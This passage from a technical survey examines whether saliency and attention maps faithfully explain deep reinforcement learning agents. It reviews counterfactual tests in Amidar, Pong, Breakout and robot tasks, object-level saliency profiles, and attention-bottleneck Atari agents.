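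- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at the same intervals;
- fixing it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The experiment used 50 samples over the first 1,000 time steps. All four manipulations lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.274 for resetting the score, 0.142 for random scores, 0.041 for a fixed score and 0.119 for a falling one. The largest correlation accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation.

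Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, all except the fixed score. Neither version deserves much weight, because the p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations, which they are not. The researchers also set saliency to zero after an agent died, when its reward stopped growing, and this alone could produce some positive correlation. The correlations are weak either way, which supports the main conclusion that the score's brightness in the saliency map does not indicate how well the agent will play.

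The map was nonetheless right to mark the score as important, because changing the score did change the agent's behaviour. Someone who had used the map only to decide what to test next would have found a real and rather surprising dependence. But the map could not show what the agent used the score for. An agent that looks up its next move from the score should be sensitive to those digits whether or not they are correct, so a faithful map of such an agent might well show steady saliency on the score even as its play got worse.

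*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) makes a similar point mathematically about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. If the class of models is rich enough, then for any score for a feature and any way the output could vary as that feature moves within a small range, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell which of two such behaviours the model has. The squared score of Greydanus and colleagues falls outside the theorem but has the same weakness.

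The agent's worse play doesn't prove that it used the score as a guide either. In training, the agent never saw a score start at 3,000 and fall, and the unfamiliar digits might disrupt the network even if the score played no part in its strategy. Amidar agents can be very fragile. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), filling in a single line segment at the start of the game cut a deep Q-network's reward by a factor of about ten, even though the change, if anything, brought the agent closer to finishing the level. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show the agent a genuine score from a different point on its route and see whether it makes the moves that belong to that point.

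### Distance to enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To test this, they recorded 1,000 frames of play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, counted along the horizontal and vertical directions. Then they moved salient enemies closer and farther away and measured saliency again. If the impression was right, saliency and distance should be negatively correlated.

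| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, normal play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For object maps, the impression was mostly wrong. Only enemy 4 showed a clear negative correlation in normal play. The published correlation for enemy 2, −0.298, looks like a misprint, since its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of −0.030 over 1,000 frames. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared.

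The study's summary reports no correlation for the perturbation maps, but in normal play all five enemies were more salient when closer, with p-values far below 0.001. The relationship was weak, accounting for between 4 and 10 per cent of the variation. It mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, with only enemy 1 keeping a small negative correlation (p = 0.01). Another factor that varies with distance in normal play, such as the stage of the game, may have produced the original pattern. The samples for the other four enemies were smaller, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

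These results are evidence against the idea that saliency rises steadily as an enemy approaches. Saliency could still depend on distance at very short range, or when an enemy is on the player's path, since a straight line fitted over all distances would obscure an effect limited to those cases.

The agent may also have had no need to judge distance. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) replaced the fixed loops that Amidar's enemies normally follow with other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. They also disabled the jump button, which lets the player get past an enemy. Without it, an A2C agent played about as well as before against enemies on their usual loops, but it died quickly under every other rule. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. Such an agent needs to know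 how far the game has progressed, which it could infer from the displayed score, although neither team tested that connection. If the agent did rely on memorised enemy paths, the explanation based on enemy distance was wrong about the policy, and the flat maps may have been right.

### How far the three tests reach

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent, not for explaining it. The tests support this as a rule for handling claims, since all three explanations sounded plausible but none held in its general form. The tests are weaker evidence of how many of the 46 published claims are false, because Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by watching play for atypical, interesting or popular behaviour, and only the tunnel was already a famous claim.

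The tests covered only A2C agents in two deterministic games. They did not include attention maps, which nine of the surveyed claims relied on. The networks were also feed-forward, with no recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the scene would not work well on agents with recurrent memory, because the memory would still hold traces of earlier versions. The Pong agent whose overlay did not highlight the ball had such a memory, so this method would not easily show what the agent relied on.

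### Later counterfactual tests

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism and looked for better evidence. Some stopped using heat maps, as in *STACHE* (2025), which cites the unreliability of saliency maps and instead offers exact counterfactual explanations for environments with a limited set of distinct states. This approach is still less common. Saulières counts five works on counterfactual states and 32 on saliency maps.

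Beylier and colleagues kept the maps, tested predictions from them, and got a more favourable result. Recolouring the bricks ruined the performance of agents whose saliency was concentrated on the bricks, but not of the others. A control change to the score display and wall altered a similar number of pixels, so the amount of disturbance cannot explain the difference. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. In Atrey and colleagues' template, this supports a link between X and B but does not identify R, because an agent could fail after a colour change whether it had been looking for tunnels or recognising familiar patterns.

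Two works from September 2026 apply the same kind of test to robots. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) masked parts of the camera image for six robot policies. Masking the object the robot had to pick up, or the place where the object had to go, did fairly little harm to most of them. Masking the gripper did the most harm to all six. The policies could apparently rely on what they had learned about where things usually are, but they needed to see their gripper. An onlooker would probably have guessed that the object mattered most. However, Atrey and colleagues would class these masks as distortions, because they alter the image and not the scene.

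*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) addresses the gap seen in the Amidar score test between what changes the output now and what affects the result later. It ranks blocks of a robot policy's input by their effect on whether the whole task succeeds, and compares this with a ranking by how much each block changes the next action, which is close to what an ordinary saliency map measures. To check each ranking, the researchers replaced its top blocks and reran the task from the same starting state. The loss of success, summarised as an area under a curve, was 0.810 for the outcome ranking and 0.670 for the next-action ranking. The check favours the outcome ranking because it resembles the way that ranking was made. When the policy kept only the top-ranked blocks, performance barely recovered under either ranking (0.104 and 0.030), so neither ranking contained a small set of top blocks that was enough to do the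 task.

Changing the game can refute an explanation, but it cannot confirm every detail of a saliency map. A stricter check is possible on the differentiable Atari console from Maier and colleagues, because the connection between input and screen is known and a map can be compared with it. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero because the cannon's position is a whole-number index, and a gradient cannot pass through it. Read as a saliency map, this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the indexing step with a smooth approximation, all of the gradient fell on the cannon.

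## Pong agents that rely on an unexpected object

Changing a game is particularly useful when two objects move together, because an agent's ordinary play cannot show which of them it depends on. In Pong, the game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the two are usually at about the same height. An agent can put its own paddle in the right place by following either one. An overlay that highlights the ball and both paddles looks sensible in both cases, because a viewer will naturally assume that the agent uses the ball to return the shot and the opponent's paddle to aim past it.

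A simple rule shows how this can happen. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent moves its own paddle towards

target = w · b + (1 − w) · e

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. As long as b and e are nearly equal, every value of w gives nearly the same target and so nearly the same score. Now suppose the opponent stops at height 60 while the ball arrives at height 120. With w = 0.8, the target is 108, which is 12 pixels from the ball. Pong's paddles are 16 pixels tall, so the agent misses, even though the ball has four times the weight of the opponent's paddle. The gradient of the target is 0.8 for the ball and 0.2 for the paddle, so a saliency map would be right to highlight both.

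### A decision tree that left out the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this kind of reliance in agents whose decisions can be traced without a saliency map. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, first list the objects in the frame with properties such as position and size. They then apply fixed formulas to the list, for example to calculate the vertical distance between two objects, and choose an action from the resulting numbers alone. The researchers train a small neural network to make this choice, then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. Anyone can follow the tree's path to see exactly how an action was computed, whereas a saliency map only estimates which parts of the input mattered.

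In Pong, the agent based its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This surprised Delfosse and colleagues, who had not known that the opponent's paddle follows the ball. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, so either height accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the other. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers.

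The tree showed only how a SCoBot behaves, so the researchers also tested ordinary convolutional agents, trained with PPO and DQN. They made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and the convolutional agents both fell to about the level of random play. Yet saliency maps of the convolutional agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the result calls into question both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail. The evidence is better for the criticism about detail. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which the agents needed, but could not show that the agents used it to work out where the ball was. The maps would be unfaithful about the ball only if the ball made no difference to the agents, and hiding the opponent doesn't test that.

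Hiding the paddle is also an imperfect test. It is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' sense, and a network might fail simply because it was never trained on Pong screens with only one paddle.

The researchers easily corrected the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents. These averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with the full list and 16.4 for the convolutional agents. The new agents could also play against the invisible opponent, but this was guaranteed because their input is the same whether or not the opponent is on the screen. Their score in the ordinary game is more informative, because it shows that they lost nothing by playing without the opponent's position. An agent can win at Pong without this information by returning steep shots that are hard to catch.

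### Stopping the opponent

A fairer test keeps every object on the screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Pong called Lazy Enemy, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The researchers make this change by editing the console's memory. Pong stores the opponent's height in two cells but keeps overwriting one of them, so only an edit to the other has any effect. An agent that followed only the ball should play about as well as before, because the opponent still moves normally whenever the ball is coming towards it.

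A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game but −12.6 in the altered version, Lazy Enemy. Random play scored −20.1. PPO agents trained on Lazy Enemy from the start reached 18.1, so the altered version is no harder to learn. The researchers also tested a few people, who scored −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 in the altered one. Because they lost heavily in both, their similar scores reveal little about how a skilled person would cope.

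*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends the test to six training algorithms, with three trained agents for each. C51, MDQN and i-DQN are variants of DQN.

| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six algorithms produced agents that went from winning to losing badly. Most still did somewhat better than random play, which would be consistent with the agents giving some weight to the ball. The IMPALA agents may not have got worse at all, since the 95 per cent intervals for their two scores overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). Training on Pong therefore does not always lead to reliance on the opponent. IMPALA differs from the other algorithms in its network, learning rule and way of collecting experience, and the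 comparison does not show which of these made its agents more robust.

In a larger human study accompanying these results, ordinary players recruited online each practised one of 15 games, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Lazy Enemy was one of the altered versions. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, which supports the claim that most of the changes make the games easier for people. However, everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

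Correlated cues also mislead agents outside Pong. Delfosse and colleagues compare their result with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. Agents learned to run to the end, and still did so when other researchers moved the coin.

### Adding up saliency by object

A viewer of saliency overlays has to judge by eye, frame by frame, how bright the opponent's paddle is compared with the ball. Beylier and colleagues instead compute one number per object, averaged over many frames. They call these numbers a hierarchical attention profile, although they compute them from saliency maps, not an attention layer.

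They start with 50 frames in which every object of interest is visible and none overlap, along with labels that assign pixels to objects. They then use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the Pac-Man overlays in Huber and colleagues' user study, in two stages. The first stage divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, and the researchers keep the smallest set of neurons that together account for at least 90 per cent of it. The second divides each of these neurons' activity among the pixels. For an object o, the profile is

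h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₖ,ₒ(x)

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output on frame x, and Rₖ,ₒ(x) is the relevance of all the object's pixels to that neuron.

Suppose a frame has two important neurons, with relevance 0.6 and 0.3. The first draws 0.5 of its relevance from the ball and 0.2 from the opponent's paddle, while the second draws 0.1 from the ball and 0.7 from the paddle. The ball's total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, and the paddle's is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.33. The two objects count equally in the profile, although the first neuron depends mainly on the ball and the second mainly on the paddle.

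The researchers use the same 50 frames throughout, so they can compare profiles from different stages of training and from different agents. This also removes the temptation to pick a frame that supports a particular conclusion. But excluding frames with overlapping objects may leave out important moments, such as when the ball meets a paddle.

The numbers also depend on the method and on object size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their own version of Pong, the ball's share of the relevance was already much higher before training. They prefer layer-wise relevance propagation partly because it places more relevance on objects. This makes its maps easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. Three other methods, based on plain gradients, averaged gradients and perturbation, placed more than 60 per cent of the relevance on the background.

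### Two balls with different rewards

Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong so that they could change the rewards while keeping the picture the same. The baseline version has one ball and the usual scoring. A second version adds another ball that earns no points. In a third, the agent also gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. The two balls set off towards the same side but in opposite vertical directions, so the agent has to choose which to go for first.

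The researchers followed ten A2C agents in each version through training. The score displays became salient first, then the balls, the opponent's paddle, and finally the agent's own paddle. The agents' scores improved at about the time their own paddle became salient.

By the end, agents in the second version had most of their ball saliency on the first ball, the only one that gave reward. Agents in the third version had more on the second ball. Beylier and colleagues compared 50 agents from each of these versions using a test of whether profiles differ more between groups than within them. The test statistic, R, was 0.97, where 0 means no separation between the groups and 1 means complete separation. The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest this test could give, because the researchers compared the result with only 99 random regroupings.

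They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents more often hit the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. This is better evidence than a set of overlays because the saliency profile matches the agents' choices, which anyone can count.

The reward may not be the only cause of the difference, because the second ball also moves differently in the two versions. It bounces off the opponent's paddle when it earns nothing, but passes through the paddle when it earns points.

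The original Pong problem also remains. Beylier and colleagues programmed the opponent to match the height of the first ball, so an agent that copied the opponent would appear to prefer that ball. The choice between two balls therefore cannot show whether an agent is following the first ball or the opponent. The Lazy Enemy change would be a natural addition to this experiment.

### Brick colours and replay memory in Breakout

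The same method produced the Breakout result. DQN and its relative QR-DQN, which had most of their saliency on the bricks, failed when the bricks changed colour, while A2C and PPO did not. DQN normally scored about 200, but QR-DQN scored about 400, much like A2C and PPO, so its failure could not be predicted from its normal score.

During training, saliency first moved from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle in all four algorithms, before scores had noticeably improved. The difference in their profiles arose later, when saliency returned to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN.

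In a 2026 revision, Beylier and colleagues tested replay buffer size as a possible cause. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. The researchers trained agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 past steps. The bricks' share of saliency was about 25 per cent with small buffers and about 60 per cent with large ones, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the researchers trained only three agents for each buffer size. Still, the experiment changes one feature of training at a time, so it is better evidence about causes than a comparison of whole algorithms.

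Results from other agents suggest that the finding may not apply to DQN in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports a Breakout test with all the bricks turned red. DQN scored 123 in the normal game and 144 with red bricks, while i-DQN fell from 259 to 103. PPO was unaffected, as in the other study. The DQN agents in the two studies came from different training runs. Agents of this kind usually receive greyscale frames, so a new colour affects them only if it changes the brightness. The red bricks may therefore have been a milder change than the one in the other study.

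When the researchers coloured the paddle and ball red instead, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. Low saliency on the bricks meant only that their colour hardly mattered, not that the agent could cope with new colours elsewhere.

### A simulated arm and four buttons

The third set of experiments moves from games to a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour shown on a display. It receives images and proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement, given as numbers such as joint angles. Since the buttons never move, an agent can learn where each one is and reach it by proprioception, using vision only to read the display. The saliency profiles were consistent with this, with more of the total saliency on proprioception than on vision.

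Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents relied too heavily on proprioception. They trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres and compared them with ten trained on fixed buttons. The agents with moving buttons had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). When they repeated the analysis with plain gradients, the average difference was in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

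This shows that a new environment can change what agents learn to use. It does not show that the original agents would have missed a moved button, because the researchers did not report moving the buttons for trained agents. The new agents also scored much lower, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the comparison is between successful agents and mostly unsuccessful ones. Moving the buttons for a trained agent and recording where it pressed would have been closer to the Lazy Enemy test.

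### Labels, controllable games and the choice of test

Object totals fix some of the faults of single overlays. They cover many frames and many agents, can show when a dependence appears during training, and lead to predictions that changing the game could prove wrong. However, someone has to decide in advance which objects to label. For example, if nobody had labelled the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to Breakout, a profile would have counted them as background.

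Mistakes in the labels also affect the totals. In a simulated driving task, Beylier and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into labels at four levels of detail. Coarse labels were more sensitive to the loss of an object, while the finest labels were more sensitive to swapped names. They suggest that automatic image segmentation could supply labels where none exist, which would save work but add errors.

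A total for each object also leaves out relations between objects, such as distance and relative speed. People can see that a SCoBot uses the distance between the paddles because that distance is one of its inputs. However, people have to supply the formulas for such inputs, and these experiments took nearly error-free object positions from the console's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues added missed detections and small position errors, versions of the agents that kept the neural network still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

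The behavioural tests require an environment that researchers can control. Researchers can freeze a paddle in an Atari game or move a button in a simulation, but breaking a correlation is much harder in real traffic, where it must be done safely, and in recorded video, where the scene cannot respond to the agent.

Even with labels and a controllable game, researchers have to think of the right test. A profile that gave a third of the saliency to the opponent's paddle would look as reasonable as the original overlay, and researchers first became suspicious because of the decision tree. They can choose tests more systematically by using object positions to calculate which objects move together, as Delfosse and colleagues did for the ball and the opponent's paddle, and separating those pairs first.

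## Attention built into the network: an Atari agent from DeepMind

The SCoBots that exposed the Pong shortcut were easy to trace, but people had to supply their objects and formulas. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind looked for a similar benefit in an agent that learns from pixels. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, they built a network in which everything the policy receives from the current frame must pass through an attention layer, whose weights can be drawn over the frame as a map.

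### From a frame to four answer vectors

The agent receives one colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels at each step. Convolutional layers reduce it to a grid of 27 × 20 cells. A convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer that stores its memory as a grid, then combines each cell with its neighbours and with the grid from the previous step. Mott and colleagues call these layers the vision core. The core outputs 128 numbers for each cell. Eight of them form the cell's key, which the agent uses to find the cell, and the other 120 form its value, the content it can pass on.

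Each key and each value also gets 64 fixed numbers that encode the cell's position. For row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns, a typical number is cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w), where u and v set how quickly the cosines vary down and across the screen.

A second recurrent network, an ordinary LSTM, chooses the actions. A small network turns its state from the previous step into four queries, one for each of four attention heads. For a head with query q, and cells with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the calculation is

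sᵢ = q · kᵢ

Aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

a = Σᵢ Aᵢ vᵢ

The score sᵢ measures how well cell i matches the query. The spatial softmax turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢ that add up to 1, and these weights are the attention map. The answer vector a is the weighted sum of all the values. It has 184 numbers, while the grid it summarises has 540 cells with 184 numbers each. The LSTM receives the four answers, the queries, and the previous action and reward, but nothing else from the frame.

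Suppose a Breakout frame had only three cells, containing the ball, the paddle and empty background. Their keys are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the query is (2, 1). The scores are 3, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If each cell's value is its column on the screen, say 10, 16 and 2, the answer is about 10.3, slightly off the ball's column because the other cells also contribute. Doubling the query raises the ball's weight to 0.98 and brings the answer to 10.1, so concentrating attention helps an agent that needs precise positions.

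### The case for a bottleneck

The attention weights are part of the agent's own calculation, unlike a perturbation map. If a cell's weight is zero in all four heads, its value cannot reach the policy at that step, because it has no path around the attention layer. Mott and colleagues therefore expected the attention map to give more assurance that the highlighted regions cause the agent's actions than an overlay would. They also pointed out that a perturbation map can miss decisions that depend on something being absent from the frame.

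This argument holds only if the faint cells are unimportant, since softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. To check this, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of its head's largest weight to zero in trained agents and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In the example above, the cut-off would be 0.084, which would remove only the background.

| Game | Score with faint weights removed, as a share of the normal score |
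|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12 |

The agents evidently get little of what they need from the faint cells, although 15 games per setting are too few to rule out a moderate loss of performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The test does not show whether the agents need every bright cell, because the researchers did not remove bright cells and record what the agents then got wrong.

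### Scores on 57 games

Interpretability would be less useful if it made the agent play badly. Researchers usually compare Atari agents by human-normalised score, on which 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human reference player. Across 57 games, Mott and colleagues report a median of 407.1 per cent for the attention agent, compared with 284.5 per cent for a feed-forward network without the bottleneck and 45.0 per cent for the same network with an LSTM.

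The lead over the feed-forward network is less clear game by game. In the paper's results table, each agent did better in 26 games, and they tied in five. The researchers' description, "competitive", is fair.

The attention agent lost badly in some games. In Chopper Command, it scored 12.3 per cent, while the feed-forward network scored 5,885.2 per cent. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) was puzzled by such results, since the agent could always spread its attention evenly. But spreading it evenly averages the values of all 540 cells, which loses most of the detail. Another reviewer asked whether the attention maps indicated why the agent failed in these games. That would have been a good test of the maps' usefulness, but the published analysis concentrates on games that the agent plays well.

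The queries appear to matter for performance. On seven games, Mott and colleagues compared the agent with one whose queries were fixed after training and one that had no queries and weighted cells by the size of their keys. The median score was 541.1 per cent for the full agent and about 275 per cent for each of the others. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that queries from the LSTM differ from fixed ones both in carrying information about the task and in changing over time, and that the comparison does not separate these differences. The queries also matter to a person reading the map, because the same frame can produce different maps depending on what happened earlier.

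### A fish in an unexpected place

An agent in a predictable game might repeat memorised moves without using the objects its attention follows. Mott and colleagues tested this in Seaquest by drawing an extra fish into the agent's frames. The fish came from the left at the start of the game, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot could not destroy the fish, which did not exist in the game itself, and the agent turned back and fired again.

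Atari agents may play from memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted recurrent agents for seven deterministic Atari games into finite-state machines, in which every dependence on the screen appears as a branch. They then removed all but one branch at each decision point. These agents ignored the screen and still scored 404 in Breakout and 21 in Pong, the same as before. A saliency map of the original agents could have highlighted objects that seemed relevant but made no difference to the score.

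That the agent shot at the fish is good evidence that it was not just replaying a sequence in Seaquest, and a NeurIPS reviewer found this "extremely convincing". It is weaker evidence about the attention map, because an agent without an attention layer might have shot at the fish too, and the researchers did not test one. They could have checked the map more directly by setting the attention weights on the fish's cells to zero and seeing whether the agent ignored the fish.

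### Paths and trip wires

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the bright areas ran along the corridors leading away from the player. When a ghost stood on such a path, a different path lit up or the agent took another route. Mott and colleagues interpret this as scanning possible future trajectories. Their evidence is videos and selected frames, so it shares the weakness Atrey and colleagues found in most saliency claims. An agent that only checked whether the nearest corridors were clear might produce similar pictures without planning anything. Placing ghosts on and off the bright path and counting how often the agent turned would help distinguish the two explanations.

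The agents also attended to empty parts of the screen. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention moved along with the player's ship, one on each side. When a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, attention was spread around the ball at first, then narrowed to a point on its path, and the paddle moved when the ball got there. The researchers call these spots trip wires.

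A trip wire may be faithful but hard to read. Suppose one number in a cell's value is 0 when the cell is empty and 1 when it contains a bullet, and the cell has a weight of 0.9. The corresponding number in the answer is 0 until the bullet arrives and then jumps to 0.9, which can trigger the dodge. The weight need not change, so the map could look the same before and after the bullet arrives. Before it arrives, a viewer would see a bright patch on a black background and might well take it for an error. A perturbation map would not help at that point, since blurring an empty black area leaves it black.

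The researchers offer a partial aid for such cases. Because each key consists of content and position, the score splits into two parts:

sᵢ = (content part) + (position part)

They colour a cell red when the content part is larger and blue when the position part is larger, with full colour when one part multiplies the weight by at least ten times as much as the other. In the racing game Enduro, one head followed the player's car and the score, mostly by content. Another acted like a trip wire, watching the road just ahead of the car mostly by position. A viewer can tell from the colours that the agent is monitoring a place, but not what it will do when something appears there. As with the paths, drawing bullets on and beside a trip wire and counting the agent's reactions would show whether the spot really works as one.

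### Agreement with perturbation saliency

Mott and colleagues compared their attention maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. They let an agent play for more than 200 frames, then applied the method to the last one. They measured the change in action probabilities instead of logits, so logit shifts that leave the policy unchanged don't count.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the perturbation map for the policy matched one attention head, and the map for the value estimate matched another head that attended further ahead along the corridors. This suggests that the heads have different roles. The feed-forward agent's maps were less focused, and its value map mostly highlighted the score display.

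The agreement between the two methods is encouraging because they work so differently. However, the researchers judged it by eye on example frames and did not calculate a correlation. A mismatch would also have been hard to interpret, because they had argued that perturbation maps miss things that attention maps can show.

### What a bright cell contains

The main weakness of the design is that, before the attention layer, each cell combines information from the pixels beneath it and from surrounding pixels, as in other convolutional networks.

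The layer sizes determine how far information can travel across the grid. After the two convolutional layers, neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart and each draws on a 20 × 20 pixel square, so the squares overlap. The convolutional LSTM combines each cell with its eight neighbours, which widens the square to 36 × 36 pixels of the current frame. It also combines neighbouring cells of the remembered grid at every step, so older information can spread one cell further each time. After about 12 steps, less than a second of play, a cell in the middle of the grid can hold information from any part of the screen.

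Although the network can do this, a trained agent may keep its information much more local. But nothing in the reward encourages it to. An agent could store "ghost approaching from the left" in the cell that contains Pac-Man. The map would then highlight Pac-Man and leave the ghost dark, even though the ghost caused Pac-Man to turn. Removing faint weights would not reveal this, because the information moves before the weights apply.

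Danesh and colleagues raise the related objection that an explanation showing only the bright cells leaves out how the agent computes its weights from the whole observation and from memory. The position of the bright spot may itself give the policy information. In the three-cell example, the answer of 10.3 contained only a position, and the agent had to compare all three cells to produce it. So it is hard to tell whether the policy depends on what is in the bright region or on how the network chose that region.

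The comparison with perturbation saliency is somewhat reassuring, since that method blurs pixels directly and the sensitive pixels lay near the bright cells. But it blurred only the current frame, so it could not detect information that had entered the grid earlier.

Later agents that use queries and keys apply them in different places. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) skips the convolutional layers and compares patches of the raw image, so a bright patch corresponds to one piece of the image, though its rank still depends on all the other patches. Only the few highest-ranked patches influence the controller, which makes the selection hard instead of soft. The agents have fewer than 4,000 parameters and averaged 914 points in a car-racing task that counts as solved above 900. *Action Q-Transformer* (Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) gives each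 action its own query, so a viewer can see separate maps for actions such as moving left and firing.

### Free-Lunch Saliency

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues at Samsung worked on the mixing problem in 2019, the same year as the DeepMind agent. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, they added an attention module to a standard network and trained it on six games. They drew each cell's weight over the whole area of the image that feeds the cell, which shows the cell's input more accurately than a small spot but produces coarse maps. The network scored similarly to the unmodified one, for example 624 against 618 in Breakout.

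They also built a version whose cells each draw on a small area. Its maps were crisp, but it scored only 866 in BeamRider, compared with 6,949 for the unmodified network. The small areas may not be the only cause, because the researchers also had to add up the features of all cells to fit this version into memory. When they did the same to the coarse version, it scored lower in all six games. They did not include position codes like those in the DeepMind agent, so the sum discarded information about where things were.

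Nikulin and colleagues checked their maps against recordings of where human players looked. Maier and colleagues point out that this compares the maps with human behaviour, not with the agent's own computation.

### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, try to get precise maps without giving up performance. They criticise earlier attention maps for being out of place, and identify two causes. One is simple geometry. Enlarging a small grid to the size of the image does not put every cell exactly over the window it came from. For a single layer with filters L pixels wide, placed every S pixels across an image W pixels wide, they give the horizontal displacement as

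D = mS(1 − c) + l(1 − cS/L), with c = 1 / (1 + (S − L)/W)

where m is the cell's number, counting from zero, and l is the position within its window. With filters 8 pixels wide placed every 4 pixels on an 84-pixel image, c is 1.05. The centre of a window is then about 2 pixels out of place at each edge of the image and correctly placed in the middle. This is a small, predictable error, and drawing each cell over its true window removes it.

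The other cause is more serious. When windows overlap, several cells contain the same object, and the network can use any of them to represent it. In the DeepMind agent's maps of Space Invaders, Pham and Cangelosi saw attention to enemies shifted to the top left in one head and to the bottom left in another. Both heads use the same grid, so the geometric error cannot explain the difference, which looks more like a result of mixing.

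Their solution, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, has two stages. The stage that produces the map uses filters that do not overlap, so L equals S and the displacement is zero. Pham and Cangelosi divide an 84 × 84 image into blocks of 3 × 3 pixels and then combine these in groups of 2 × 2. Each cell of the resulting 14 × 14 grid depends only on its own 6 × 6 pixels. Two small layers compute a score from each cell's features, and softmax converts the scores into a single map of weights. The network then multiplies each cell's features by that cell's weight to get the masked features.

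The second stage applies ordinary overlapping convolutions to the masked features, since these convolutions help the agent learn. The mixing happens only after the network has computed the map, so a bright cell refers to the pixels beneath it. In the main version, those pixels come from the last four frames, so a moving ball leaves a bright trail and the map doesn't show which frame mattered.

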